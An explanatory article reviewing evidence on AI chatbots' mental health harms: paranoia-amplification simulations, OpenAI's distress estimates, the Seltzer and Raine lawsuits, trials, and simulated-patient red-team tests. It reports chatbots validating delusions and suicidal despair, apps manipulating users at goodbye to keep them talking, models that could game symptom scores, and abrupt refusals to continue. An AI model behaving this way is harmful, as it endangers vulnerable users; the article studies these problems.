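Chatbots can also become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. Microsoft temporarily capped the length of Bing chats in 2023 after finding that long ones were more likely to stray from the intended tone. OpenAI has acknowledged a similar weakness in its safeguards. In a 40-turn test about suicide and self-harm, its August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer acceptable replies as the conversation went on, while the October version was more stable. Developers can therefore reduce this loss of reliability, though a stable model could still affirm a delusion it fails to detect.

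### Simulations of mutual amplification

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) call this feedback loop "bidirectional belief amplification". They compare it to a *folie à deux*, in which two people reinforce a delusion they share. To test the idea, they had one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play a user and another play the chatbot.

The simulated users started with different levels of paranoia. Each conversation began with the user saying that their team hadn't invited them to lunch and asking whether this was deliberate. The researchers gave the chatbot one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing, and ran 300 conversations of ten turns each. A third copy of the model rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

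Paranoia spread in both directions between the chatbot and the user. A more paranoid message from the chatbot predicted a more paranoid one from the user on the next turn (coefficient 0.374), and the user's messages also had an effect on the chatbot's (0.450), after adjusting for how paranoid each side's earlier messages had been.

These two coefficients don't by themselves show that paranoia will keep rising. That also depends on how much of its own paranoia each side carries over from one turn to the next. If both sides carry over the same share, *p*, a simplified version of the loop is

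user's next level = *p* × user's level + 0.374 × chatbot's level

chatbot's next level = *p* × chatbot's level + 0.450 × user's level

Once the user and chatbot settle into a pattern, each turn multiplies any extra paranoia by *p* + √(0.374 × 0.450), or about *p* + 0.41. If *p* is 0.5, the multiplier is 0.91 and the extra paranoia fades, but if *p* is 0.7, the multiplier is 1.11 and the extra paranoia nearly triples in ten turns. A chatbot that challenged the user a little more could therefore keep the paranoia from growing.

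The simulation shows that a language model can adapt to paranoia in an unhelpful way, but it is much weaker evidence about people. No human took part, and a real user might have lost interest, dismissed the reply or turned to someone else. The same small model played both roles and scored the results, and some of the chatbot personas were designed to reinforce paranoia.

Some human evidence supports one half of the loop. Dohnány and colleagues cite an experiment in which the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies influenced users' moods. Two of them also report seeing similar dynamics in UK clinic patients with emerging psychosis or mania. The team describes much of its proposal as speculative and says nobody knows how common the loop is.

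### What 119 papers say about rates

The broadest review of the evidence on harm reaches a similar conclusion. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) found 119 relevant papers in searches that ended in November 2025 and sorted them into five groups.

| Subject | Papers | Main evidence | What remains unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
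| Harms in general | 32 | Argument and commentary | How often each harm occurs |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 tests using written scenarios | Whether bad replies hurt real users |
| Overreliance for thinking and study | 15 | Correlations, interviews and three experiments | Long-term effects |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | 19 correlational surveys taken at one time | What causes what |
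| Psychosis | 7 | Six conceptual papers and one test of chatbots | Whether a chatbot's agreement worsens patients' delusions |

The review's list of 22 types of harm comes entirely from the 32 papers of argument and commentary. It ranges from suicide and psychosis to an oversupply of chatbots that leaves people unable to choose. Data security appears in 13 of those papers, false information in 12 and the danger to people with severe conditions in nine. These counts reflect what writers worry about, so they aren't evidence that privacy breaches hurt more people than suicidal crises do.

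Tests using written scenarios show that chatbots sometimes respond badly to a description of suicidal thoughts or psychosis, but not whether patients are harmed as a result, since a real patient might ignore the bad advice. Most of these tests also start a fresh chat, whereas real users often have a long history with the chatbot. Only two of the 29 papers on mental health support studied conversations between patients and chatbots.

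The definition used can greatly change the rate. Diel and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence, while OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. The first figure comes from a questionnaire that includes mild symptoms and the second from software that scans chats for warning signs, so neither is a rate of diagnosed cases.

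Diel and colleagues deliberately left out research on benefits, so their review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. They also included preprints and didn't assess the quality of individual studies.

### OpenAI's estimates

Only the companies can search conversations on a large scale, and they were late to look for signs of harm. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators used to look for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations but did not search chats for signs of self-harm or distress.

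OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users showed three kinds of warning sign.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, out of 800 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%* | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
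| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

*This figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

The number of people is the share multiplied by the number of weekly users, for example 0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000. The three rows can't be added together because one person may show several signs. The weekly figures also can't be multiplied by 52 to get a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

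False alarms could make up a large part of these numbers. If 150 of every 100,000 users are planning suicide and the software detects 120 of them, wrongly flagging just 0.1% of everyone else would add about 100 people. The company would then report a rate of 0.22% instead of the true 0.15%, and nearly half of the people flagged would not be planning suicide. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The software can also miss people who hide their intentions or never mention them to ChatGPT.

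In an OpenAI test, GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were difficult and says the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so multiplying 9% by 1.2 million would not show how many people get a bad reply each week. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* misreports what is apparently this result as an admission that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time. The standard is also partly a matter of opinion, since clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

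OpenAI's later updates don't include new prevalence estimates. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly use at more than 900 million people in February. If the October rate still applied, about 1.35 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning each week. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), from May, reports that safe replies in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, but gives no starting rate. The rate could have risen from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%.

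### Why the numbers show neither causation nor prevention

The figure of 1.2 million people a week counts users who appear to be in distress, whatever the cause. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal.

The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or about 9 in every 100,000. If ChatGPT's 800 million users died by suicide at the same rate, there would be about 72,000 deaths a year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. This estimate is rough because its users differ from the world's population in age and nationality. Still, journalists could find many deaths following conversations with ChatGPT whether it was harmful, harmless or helpful.

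By the same calculation, if ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' risk by 1%, about 720 more or fewer people would die each year. A change of that size would be hard to see in national statistics, which move by more than that for other reasons.

OpenAI's figures can't show prevention either, because the company measures ChatGPT's replies and not what users do next. Someone who gets the number of a crisis line may call it, ignore it or feel dismissed. Researchers would need to follow people after the conversation to find out. Morrin proposes having clinicians report suspected cases and letting patients donate transcripts, which researchers could link to hospital admissions and self-harm records.

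### The deaths of Sewell Seltzer and Adam Raine

Two lawsuits have shaped public debate about whether companies contribute to such deaths by pursuing engagement. Sewell Seltzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October.

Garcia's complaint describes a boy who had a romantic and sexual relationship with a character, became attached to it, lost sleep, withdrew from other people and had trouble at school. It alleges that Character.AI made its characters seem like real people to keep children using the app, despite knowing the danger. This closely resembles the loop Morrin describes, but it is one side's account.

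Character.AI expressed sympathy for the family, denied the allegations and pointed to safety features it had added. In court, it argued that the US Constitution protects its chatbot's output as speech. Google said it had not created or managed the app. In May 2025, the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury will decide whether the app's design caused Seltzer's death. States later sued Character.AI, and the company went bankrupt.

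Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, according to the AI Incident Database's account of his parents' complaint. By late autumn he was asking it whether he had a mental illness. His parents allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant within a few months and thousands of chats.

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. They blame features that they say OpenAI designed to create psychological dependence, including ChatGPT's memory, human-sounding empathy and tendency to validate whatever he wrote. In October, they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had also weakened its rules on conversations about suicide to keep users engaged.

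In November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death. It said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use, including by bypassing its safeguards.

Those 100 messages show that the chatbot often recognised the danger, but they don't settle the matter, because the family's complaint is largely about the conversations that continued afterwards. OpenAI's point about Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts is relevant to whether ChatGPT started the crisis, but it doesn't rule out that the chatbot made it worse. The sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew can't be to blame, because it came out about two weeks after he died, so if his parents are right, the fault lay in the ordinary version of GPT-4o.

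By February 2026, the Raine case had not gone to trial. That month, OpenAI announced that a court had coordinated a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. The company asked people to reserve judgement until the facts emerged in court.

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 that included notifications meant to warn parents about their teenager's use. A report covered in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) found that these alerts did not work as intended.

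### Harm in supervised trials

Therabot's staff contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, or about 14 times per 100 people given the app. This rate isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's much lower 0.15%, because the trial recruited people for their symptoms or risk, lasted eight weeks instead of one, and had staff reading the conversations. The contacts record concerns about participants rather than harm caused by Therabot. The 13 contacts to correct an inappropriate reply are closer to a count of the chatbot's errors.

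Trials of this size can't rule out rare but serious harms. If a study of *n* people records no cases of a harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For Therabot's 106 users, that is 2.8%. Even if all 1,301 participants in Yuan and colleagues' ten trials had used a chatbot and none had come to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.23%, or 2,300 people per million users.

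A trial large enough to detect an effect on suicide deaths would be impractical. If 9 in 100,000 people would otherwise die by suicide in a year, researchers would need about 260,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of that rate. They would also have to stop the trial if they began to see such an effect.

Researchers often exclude people with psychosis, mania or active suicidal thoughts from these trials, and the chatbots tested have safeguards that ordinary assistants may lack. A good safety record in a trial therefore applies to a screened group using a monitored product. Diel and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier reviews, which mostly cover structured use with clinical oversight, although most reports of severe harm come from people using general-purpose assistants on their own.

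The safety evidence is limited even for chatbots built for mental health care. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbot Interventions*, a review of 21 studies, found that most were at an early stage. A second review, *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, reports that little is understood about how developers build safety into these products. Trials would be easier to compare if all researchers reported suicidal crises, worsening symptoms and harmful replies separately, and gave the number of people affected by each in the chatbot and control groups.

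### The risk of having no support

For someone with no therapist and nobody to call, the alternative to a flawed chatbot may be no support at all. Dohnány and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which about 3% said the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These students chose to use Replika and judged its effect themselves, and a survey of current users can't include anyone who died. Still, their accounts are the same general kind of evidence as the reports of harm, and a fair assessment would count both.

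Some people who confide in a chatbot do have other people they could tell, though. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts and later died by suicide. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) notes that ChatGPT didn't encourage her to kill herself, but that it also didn't report the danger, which a human therapist would have had to do. At that time, OpenAI sent suicidal users to crisis lines and did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, citing privacy.

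In her case, ChatGPT may have let her express thoughts she would otherwise have kept to herself, but it may also have eased her distress just enough that she never told a person who could have intervened. A duty to report could save some people in her position, but it would also discourage others from confiding in a chatbot, and nobody has measured which group is larger.

Some chatbots refuse to continue a conversation once a user mentions suicide, which also has risks. Morrin points to research on crisis lines, where callers often improve during supported contact and an unplanned disconnection can interrupt that progress. Developers shouldn't assume that a chatbot's refusal is safe, although this research doesn't prove that it is harmful.

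### Who appears most vulnerable

The clearest clinical warning is for people with or prone to psychosis or mania. NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026) reports that researchers in Denmark searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for cases where chatbot use appeared to have done harm. They mainly found worsened delusions, along with possible worsening of mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

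Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that these cases are only "the tip of the iceberg", because the team could find only those that staff had written down. He also says the study does not prove causation, and some patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped, such as to understand their symptoms. The rate of harm among users can't be calculated from the records, because they don't show how many patients used chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of people seeking psychotherapy at a German hospital, reports that there are few estimates of use among patients.

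Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse* describes 12 patients whom the psychiatrist Keith Sakata saw in hospital with severe psychotic symptoms after obsessive chatbot use. Many had other risk factors, such as mental illness or drug use. Sakata thinks chatbots speed up and intensify psychosis in people who are already vulnerable. That is plausible, but obsessive use could also be an early symptom, since people in a manic episode may become absorbed in almost any activity.

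One likely reason for this vulnerability is that some people with psychosis form confident beliefs from very little evidence, so they may give too much weight to a single agreeable reply. In the only study of psychosis Diel and colleagues found that wasn't purely conceptual, chatbots reinforced delusions more readily when simulated users hinted at their delusions than when they stated them openly. If this holds for real people, chatbots may be least reliable in the early stages of a delusion, when it is still easy to mistake for an ordinary worry.

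The evidence about adolescents is more mixed than the court cases suggest. Diel and colleagues describe a study that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This suggests that anxious or depressed teenagers are more likely to become dependent, but it doesn't show that chatbots made them ill. The claim that heavy use impairs young people's social development came from one conceptual paper. Lawsuits can't show whether teenagers are seriously harmed more often than adults, because families, lawyers and journalists may be more likely to pursue a case when a child has died.

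The case that other groups are at higher risk is mostly theoretical. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that people with social anxiety or insecure attachment may prefer a companion that never rejects them, and that people with autistic traits may be more likely to see a chatbot as human. They also expect isolated people to use chatbots more and to have fewer chances to check a belief with someone else. None of this establishes how much more often these people come to serious harm.

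In *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre says troubling cases are rare and more likely in people with existing mental health problems, but can also occur in people with none. He typically sees them in people who use chatbots for hours on end, often instead of sleeping, eating or seeing anyone. A company could detect that pattern without knowing anyone's diagnosis, but it would also flag healthy users, such as a student working through the night before a deadline.

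## Whether chatbots can be built to serve patients' outcomes instead of retention

A company that can tell when someone has been chatting all night can use that knowledge to keep them talking or to suggest that they go to sleep. Some developers and researchers therefore take a middle position between the proponents of therapy chatbots and the critics of companion apps. They object to what companies reward when they train a model or choose between two versions, not to emotional responsiveness itself. They would keep chatbots that read a user's mood but judge them by whether users get better. In De Freitas and colleagues' audit, Flourish was the one app that never used manipulation when users said goodbye, which suggests that a company can run a companion app this way.

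In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI similarly says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It adds that often "less time in the product is a sign it worked". It argues that people whom ChatGPT really helps will want more help and keep subscribing.

Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026) argue in *TherapyProbe* that therapy chatbots should stay empathetic but, after a few validating replies, offer a coping strategy or help the user reconsider the thought behind the distress.

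In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, giving hearts a modest weight in the reward was enough to make a model say goodbye more often. A reward for recovery might change a model's behaviour just as much. People who take the middle position also don't have to defend every kind of warmth. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, relationship-seeking chatbots made people more attached without improving their mental health, so a chatbot could probably respond to a user's feelings without claiming any of its own.

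### Why usage data tend to win

Sceptics mostly accept that recovery would be a better objective than retention, but they doubt that companies will stick to it, because recovery is much slower and more expensive to measure than usage.

The delay also makes training harder. The PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, so a developer can't tell from a score which reply helped. The average Therabot participant sent about 260 messages, so a developer who trained on the change in that person's score would have one result for about 260 replies. Rewarding continued conversation would give a result after nearly every reply. With 800 such users, the developer would have 800 symptom results and roughly 208,000 engagement results, and a new job or a change of medication could account for much of the change in symptom scores.

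In the same statement, OpenAI says it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. This is a measure of retention, which can be high even when users aren't getting better. OpenAI has since introduced advertising in ChatGPT, which gives it a reason to want more conversations on the free tier. This doesn't show that OpenAI trains its models to prolong conversations, but it does mean that the company's interests are less closely aligned with its users' than the statement suggests.

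### Two versions that rank differently

Suppose a company gives two versions of a therapy chatbot, each to 500 people with moderate depression. Version A ends every reply with an open question, while Version B ends the conversation once the user has finished an exercise. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| After eight weeks (invented figures) | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
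| People still using it | 300 | 200 |
| Weekly minutes, averaged over all 500 | 60 | 30 |
| Fall in PHQ-9 among people still using it | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Fall in PHQ-9 among people who stopped | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Fall in PHQ-9 among all 500 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Version A has much higher weekly minutes and retention, but patients using Version B score two points better on symptoms, a *d* of about 0.36 if the standard deviation is 5.5.

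A symptom questionnaire can rank the two versions wrongly if it appears only inside the app. Only people who still use the app will answer it, and the people version B helped most have already left, so version A will look better, by 2.5 points to 1.5. To rank the versions correctly, the company has to contact former users, who have little reason to reply.

A company might also try to balance the two goals by scoring each version as

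fall in PHQ-9 + *c* × weekly minutes

Version A then scores 2.5 + 60*c* and version B scores 4.5 + 30*c*, so A scores higher when *c* is greater than 1/15. This means the company will choose the less effective version if it values 15 extra minutes a week more than a one-point fall in depression, even if it also cares about patients' health.

### Rewards based on symptoms or well-being

The most direct remedy is to reward a model for improvements in patients' symptoms or well-being several weeks after a conversation. Training would then no longer favor replies that please patients in the moment but leave them worse off later. Developers could also train a second model to predict the later score from the conversation. This would give faster feedback, but it would also reward replies that raise the predicted score without helping the patient.

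A chatbot can influence self-reported symptoms just as it can influence thumbs-up ratings. It could raise its score by telling users how far they have come just before they fill in the questionnaire, or by persuading them that their bad nights don't count. It could also discourage severely ill users, who are less likely to improve, from using it. When Williams and colleagues trained models on simulated approval, filters and safety data removed only part of the harm, so there is little reason to expect them to solve this problem. A better safeguard would be for someone outside the company to collect the scores, including those of people who quit, and compare them with those of a randomly assigned control group. That is close to running a permanent clinical trial, so the sceptics' point about cost applies here too.

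### Limits on relationship-seeking

Other safeguards restrict what a chatbot may do, and developers can apply them before there is evidence of recovery. Chandra and colleagues recommend explaining at the start what kind of relationship the chatbot offers, avoiding statements such as "I care deeply about you" and occasionally reminding users that they are talking to software. Developers can try to produce this behavior with instructions, training or steering vectors.

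A ban on particular phrases would be easy to evade. "I'll be waiting to hear how it goes" doesn't profess love, but it invites the user back, and Chandra and colleagues list it as a way of cultivating dependence. A chatbot could also stop saying that it missed someone and instead greet them with an intimate detail from last week. Checking whether users become more distressed about losing access would be harder to evade than counting forbidden phrases. Reducing warmth could also undermine treatment, since people in Kirk and colleagues' trial liked the colder models less, and a patient who finds a chatbot cold may give up on the exercises.

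### Letting users leave

Farewells are easier to test because a developer can send a model thousands of goodbyes before release and count how often it replies without trying to keep the user talking. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people who got a plain goodbye sent almost no further messages, so switching to plain goodbyes would probably work as intended.

But the rule only covers the moment after a goodbye. A chatbot rewarded for long sessions could still raise an intriguing question just before the user says goodbye, and the app could send a notification the next morning. A developer who applies the rule too strictly may end up with a chatbot that says goodbye too early, as Meta's model did.

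A prompt goodbye may also be wrong for someone in danger. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* compares six older models, of which only Claude and Grok 3 consistently invited people in crisis to keep talking. Sentio considers it an open question whether continuing or stopping is safer. Further conversation might support someone until a person can reach them, but a chatbot that can't ensure their safety might do better to stop and insist that they contact a crisis service. Any exception for emergencies creates another loophole, because a model rewarded for longer conversations could learn to treat ordinary sadness as a crisis.

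### Break reminders

Break reminders interrupt the session without changing the model. OpenAI introduced them in August 2025, using a pop-up to tell users they have been chatting a while and ask whether it is a good time for a break. The two buttons are labeled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The second is an odd label for an exit button, since someone who wants to stop because the conversation upset them has to either call it helpful or close the app.

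A company can weaken a break reminder by showing it late or making it easy to dismiss. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting the timing and form of its reminders so that they feel natural. If it judged them by how few people complained, it would probably end up with reminders that few users notice. Companies could weaken the reminders that some US states now require in the same way. To show whether reminders work, companies could publish the share of users who stop within a few minutes of seeing one.

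### Prompts towards human contact

A chatbot can also encourage people to talk to someone else. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age, and it should point teenagers who seem to need more support towards parents, teachers, counsellors or other people they trust. Zhao and colleagues found that people who gave up AI saw others more often, which gives some reason to think this could help.

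The easiest way for a chatbot to pass a test of this behaviour is to end every reply with "consider reaching out to someone you trust", but users will soon learn to skip that sentence. A specific question such as "Could you ring your sister before Friday?" is more useful, particularly if the chatbot asks on Saturday how the call went. But the follow-up question also brings the user back to the app, so the same feature can serve recovery or retention. The chatbot also has to know enough about the user's home to avoid sending them to confide in the person who is hurting them.

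### Transfer to a clinician

The strongest safeguard is a transfer to a human who can take responsibility. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) points out that general-purpose chatbots usually can't verify who or where a user is, contact the right service or confirm that the person got help. The referral they offer is therefore often just a phone number.

A real transfer to human care requires staff on duty, a rule for when responsibility passes to them, knowledge of local services and someone to follow up. It also raises the question of when to intervene against a user's wishes. Therabot's 28 staff contacts for 106 participants give an idea of the workload.

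Because staff are expensive, a company has a reason to raise the threshold for transferring users to a clinician until few meet it. It could also send every difficult patient to a clinic, which would make the chatbot's results look good. Counting how many people actually spoke to a clinician, and including their outcomes in the chatbot's results, would discourage both practices.

### What companies report

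OpenAI began publishing a score for emotional reliance in October 2025. Another language model grades whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. The updated GPT-5 complied 97% of the time, up from 50%, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. On conversations involving psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, compliance rose from 27% to 92%.

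Human experts found a smaller improvement. OpenAI reports that in their review of 677 replies to difficult mental health conversations, the new model gave 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. The two results use different baselines, so they don't contradict each other, but the smaller one deserves at least as much attention. Neither result measures whether users became less dependent, and a person can come to rely on a chatbot even if all its replies follow the rules.

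The GPT-6 Astra system card, published in September 2026, reports that the model scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six of its tests for users under 18, including one for emotional reliance. OpenAI built these tests from unusually hard cases and warns that the scores don't estimate how often problems occur in ordinary use.

Five weeks later, the advocacy group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Both assessments could be right, because OpenAI compared a model with its predecessor, while Common Sense Media assessed whether the product was good enough for teenagers.

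Anthropic concentrates on slightly different problems. In December 2025, it described its work on user well-being as covering two areas, conversations about suicide and self-harm, and sycophancy. Replies about suicide and self-harm got worse in some respects with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released in 2026, and Anthropic dealt with most of the problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat service. Mythos 5.1 then had mixed results on a set of safety tests that includes user well-being, though Anthropic again found that the prompt helped.

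This fix is quick, but it doesn't reach people who use the same model through another company's app with a different prompt. It may also help less than AI companies hope. In 2026, the research group Transluce tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. It found that models were not generally safer in the companies' own chat apps than through the interfaces they sell to developers, except that the apps showed banners pointing to crisis resources.

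Companies have also begun to test a wider range of conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges that most evaluations have focused on emergencies and presents a new one, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that also covers everyday stress and relationships. Such scores may not separate the best models, though. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) compares 20 models on 610 mental health conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI test that Anthropic and Meta also use, and finds the leading models statistically tied.

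### Tests with simulated patients

Evaluators increasingly test chatbots by having another language model play a distressed user over many turns. The American company Sword Health feared that existing tests led developers to optimise for the wrong things, so it tested 12 models this way with a system called MindEval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes a section on tests with adversarial simulated users.

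In TherapyProbe, Chandra and colleagues tested three small open-source mental health chatbots. When a user asked directly about suicide, the chatbots gave suitable crisis resources in 85% to 92% of cases. The researchers then had a model play six patients who differed in diagnosis, attachment style and willingness to cooperate. At each turn, the patient could take one of six approaches, such as seeking validation, expressing more distress or revealing a crisis. A search program tried many sequences of these approaches and pursued those that led the chatbot to fail.

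It found 67 distinct routes to failure. The most common type, accounting for 19 of them, was a "validation spiral", in which the chatbot keeps endorsing a user's despair. In one conversation, the patient says everyone would be better off without them, and the chatbot calls the feeling understandable. Seven turns later, the patient sees no point in continuing, and the chatbot replies that their exhaustion "is valid". Each answer sounds kind, but the chatbot never asks about suicide or offers any way to cope.

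TherapyProbe is good evidence that these chatbots keep validating a user who is getting worse, but it can't show how many real users would get worse. The 67 routes aren't a failure rate, because the program was designed to find failures. They also don't show that validation made the patient worse, because the program could increase the patient's distress to expose a failure. Three mental health practitioners found the validation spirals concerning, rating their severity 3.8 out of 5 on average. The automated detector was only moderately accurate, with a score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect.

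*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how conversations with chatbots affect patients. GPT-4o played people with depression, delusions or psychosis who talked to four popular Character.AI characters, including a sadistic villain and a domineering chief executive. It filled in a symptom questionnaire before and after each ten-round conversation. Depression scores rose in 34.4% of conversations in one dialogue style and 44.8% in the other. Delusion scores rose in more than 90% of conversations in both styles.

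These figures count any increase, even of one point. In the style with the higher rate, only 10.4% of depression scores rose by the five points that clinicians consider meaningful. A real person's answers about their sleep and appetite over two weeks also shouldn't change much after one chat. The study did not include a neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the increase may reflect how GPT-4o answers a questionnaire after any long conversation. Another model was also set up to steer the conversation towards sensitive topics.

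Qiu and colleagues also built a safeguard called EmoGuard, which comes close to an outcome-based objective. Every three turns, it reviews the user's emotions and reasoning and advises the character how to respond. When a simulated patient's PHQ-9 score rises by three points or more, the system looks for the cause in the conversation and revises its own guidelines. In the two settings tested, the share of simulated patients whose scores rose by five points or more fell to zero, from 9.4% in one and 4.2% in the other.

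The character kept its personality while its replies became less harmful, which supports the middle position. But the evidence is limited. Elsewhere, the same paper gives starting rates of 29.2% and 8.3% for these two settings. If each test used 24 conversations, as the main experiment did, a true rate of up to about 12% could still produce zero cases. EmoGuard also learned from the same kind of simulated patient that was later used to test it, so its improvements may be specific to patients simulated by GPT-4o.

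Larger evaluations suggest that newer models handle obvious crises much better. Transluce ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model versions released from May 2024 to July 2026. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, for example by helping to write a farewell note.

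The Seattle company Mpathic tested six major AI models in role plays of 10 to 15 turns that 50 clinicians designed. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the risk was indirect or emerged slowly, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

K-Bench suggests that a kind tone can hide poor exploration of risk. Vowels and colleagues ran 125 configurations of 33 models through 200 simulated cases of up to 20 turns each. Nearly all scored highly for supportive conversation, but their scores for exploring risk, for instance by asking how immediate it was or what might protect the person, ranged from 22.1 to 93.1 out of 100. Telling models to act therapeutically did not reliably improve how well they explored risk, raising that score in 24 matched comparisons and lowering it in 37.

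### How far simulated patients can stand in for real ones

Simulated patients let researchers give every model the same case, which is impossible with real people, and they put nobody in danger. Their language can also be fairly realistic. Vowels and colleagues found substantial overlap between their simulated patients' messages and 50 real conversations between users and a voice chatbot called Amanda. However, the studies those conversations came from had excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison covers only simulated patients with no risk and can't show whether the suicidal or abused ones talk like real people in those situations. Transluce had a broader check, because OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude.

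Developers can also tune a model to a known test without making it safer elsewhere. K-Bench keeps its cases private for that reason, but this means outsiders can't fully check the test. Transluce has released its simulated users and transcripts so that others can examine them, though developers can also train on them.

Even with realistic wording, simulated patients couldn't settle the question of retention, because they don't lie awake after a chat, cancel dinner with a friend or delete the app once they feel better. Twenty turns are also few compared with the hundreds of messages in the worst reported cases. A company can therefore use these tests to catch replies that no patient should receive, but not to find out which of two acceptable chatbots leaves more people well after eight weeks. Vowels and colleagues say that measuring symptoms and help-seeking will require following people who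 use a real service.

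## How laws, regulators and courts separate care from manipulation

Studies of people using a real service take years, and legislators have acted before the results are in. On the precautionary view, nobody should offer a chatbot as therapy until good evidence shows that it is safe and works, just as a drug company must run trials before selling a drug. People in crisis are poorly placed to judge a treatment, and a trial of a few hundred people can easily miss a rare harm. Chatbots also lack the professional licence that a therapist can lose for harming a patient.

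### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

In August 2025, Illinois passed one of the strictest laws on AI in therapy, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. A licensed professional must conduct any therapy offered to the public in the state, whether or not it involves AI. Professionals may use AI for administrative work and, subject to consent rules, for support such as preparing notes. They may not let it "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication" or "detect emotions or mental states". Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

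The law therefore bans emotional adaptation itself in therapy. A service like the one in the Therabot trial would apparently break the law even if staff read every conversation, because the chatbot talks to the patient. The Act also makes no exception for products that have done well in trials, so it goes further than the precautionary argument requires.

In another respect, the law is fairly narrow. It exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. A general-purpose assistant that never presents itself as a therapist probably isn't covered, so someone in Chicago can still confide in ChatGPT. The ban may do more to remove products backed by clinicians than products that aren't. Supporters can reply that the label matters because people trust a "therapist" more than they trust a chatbot.

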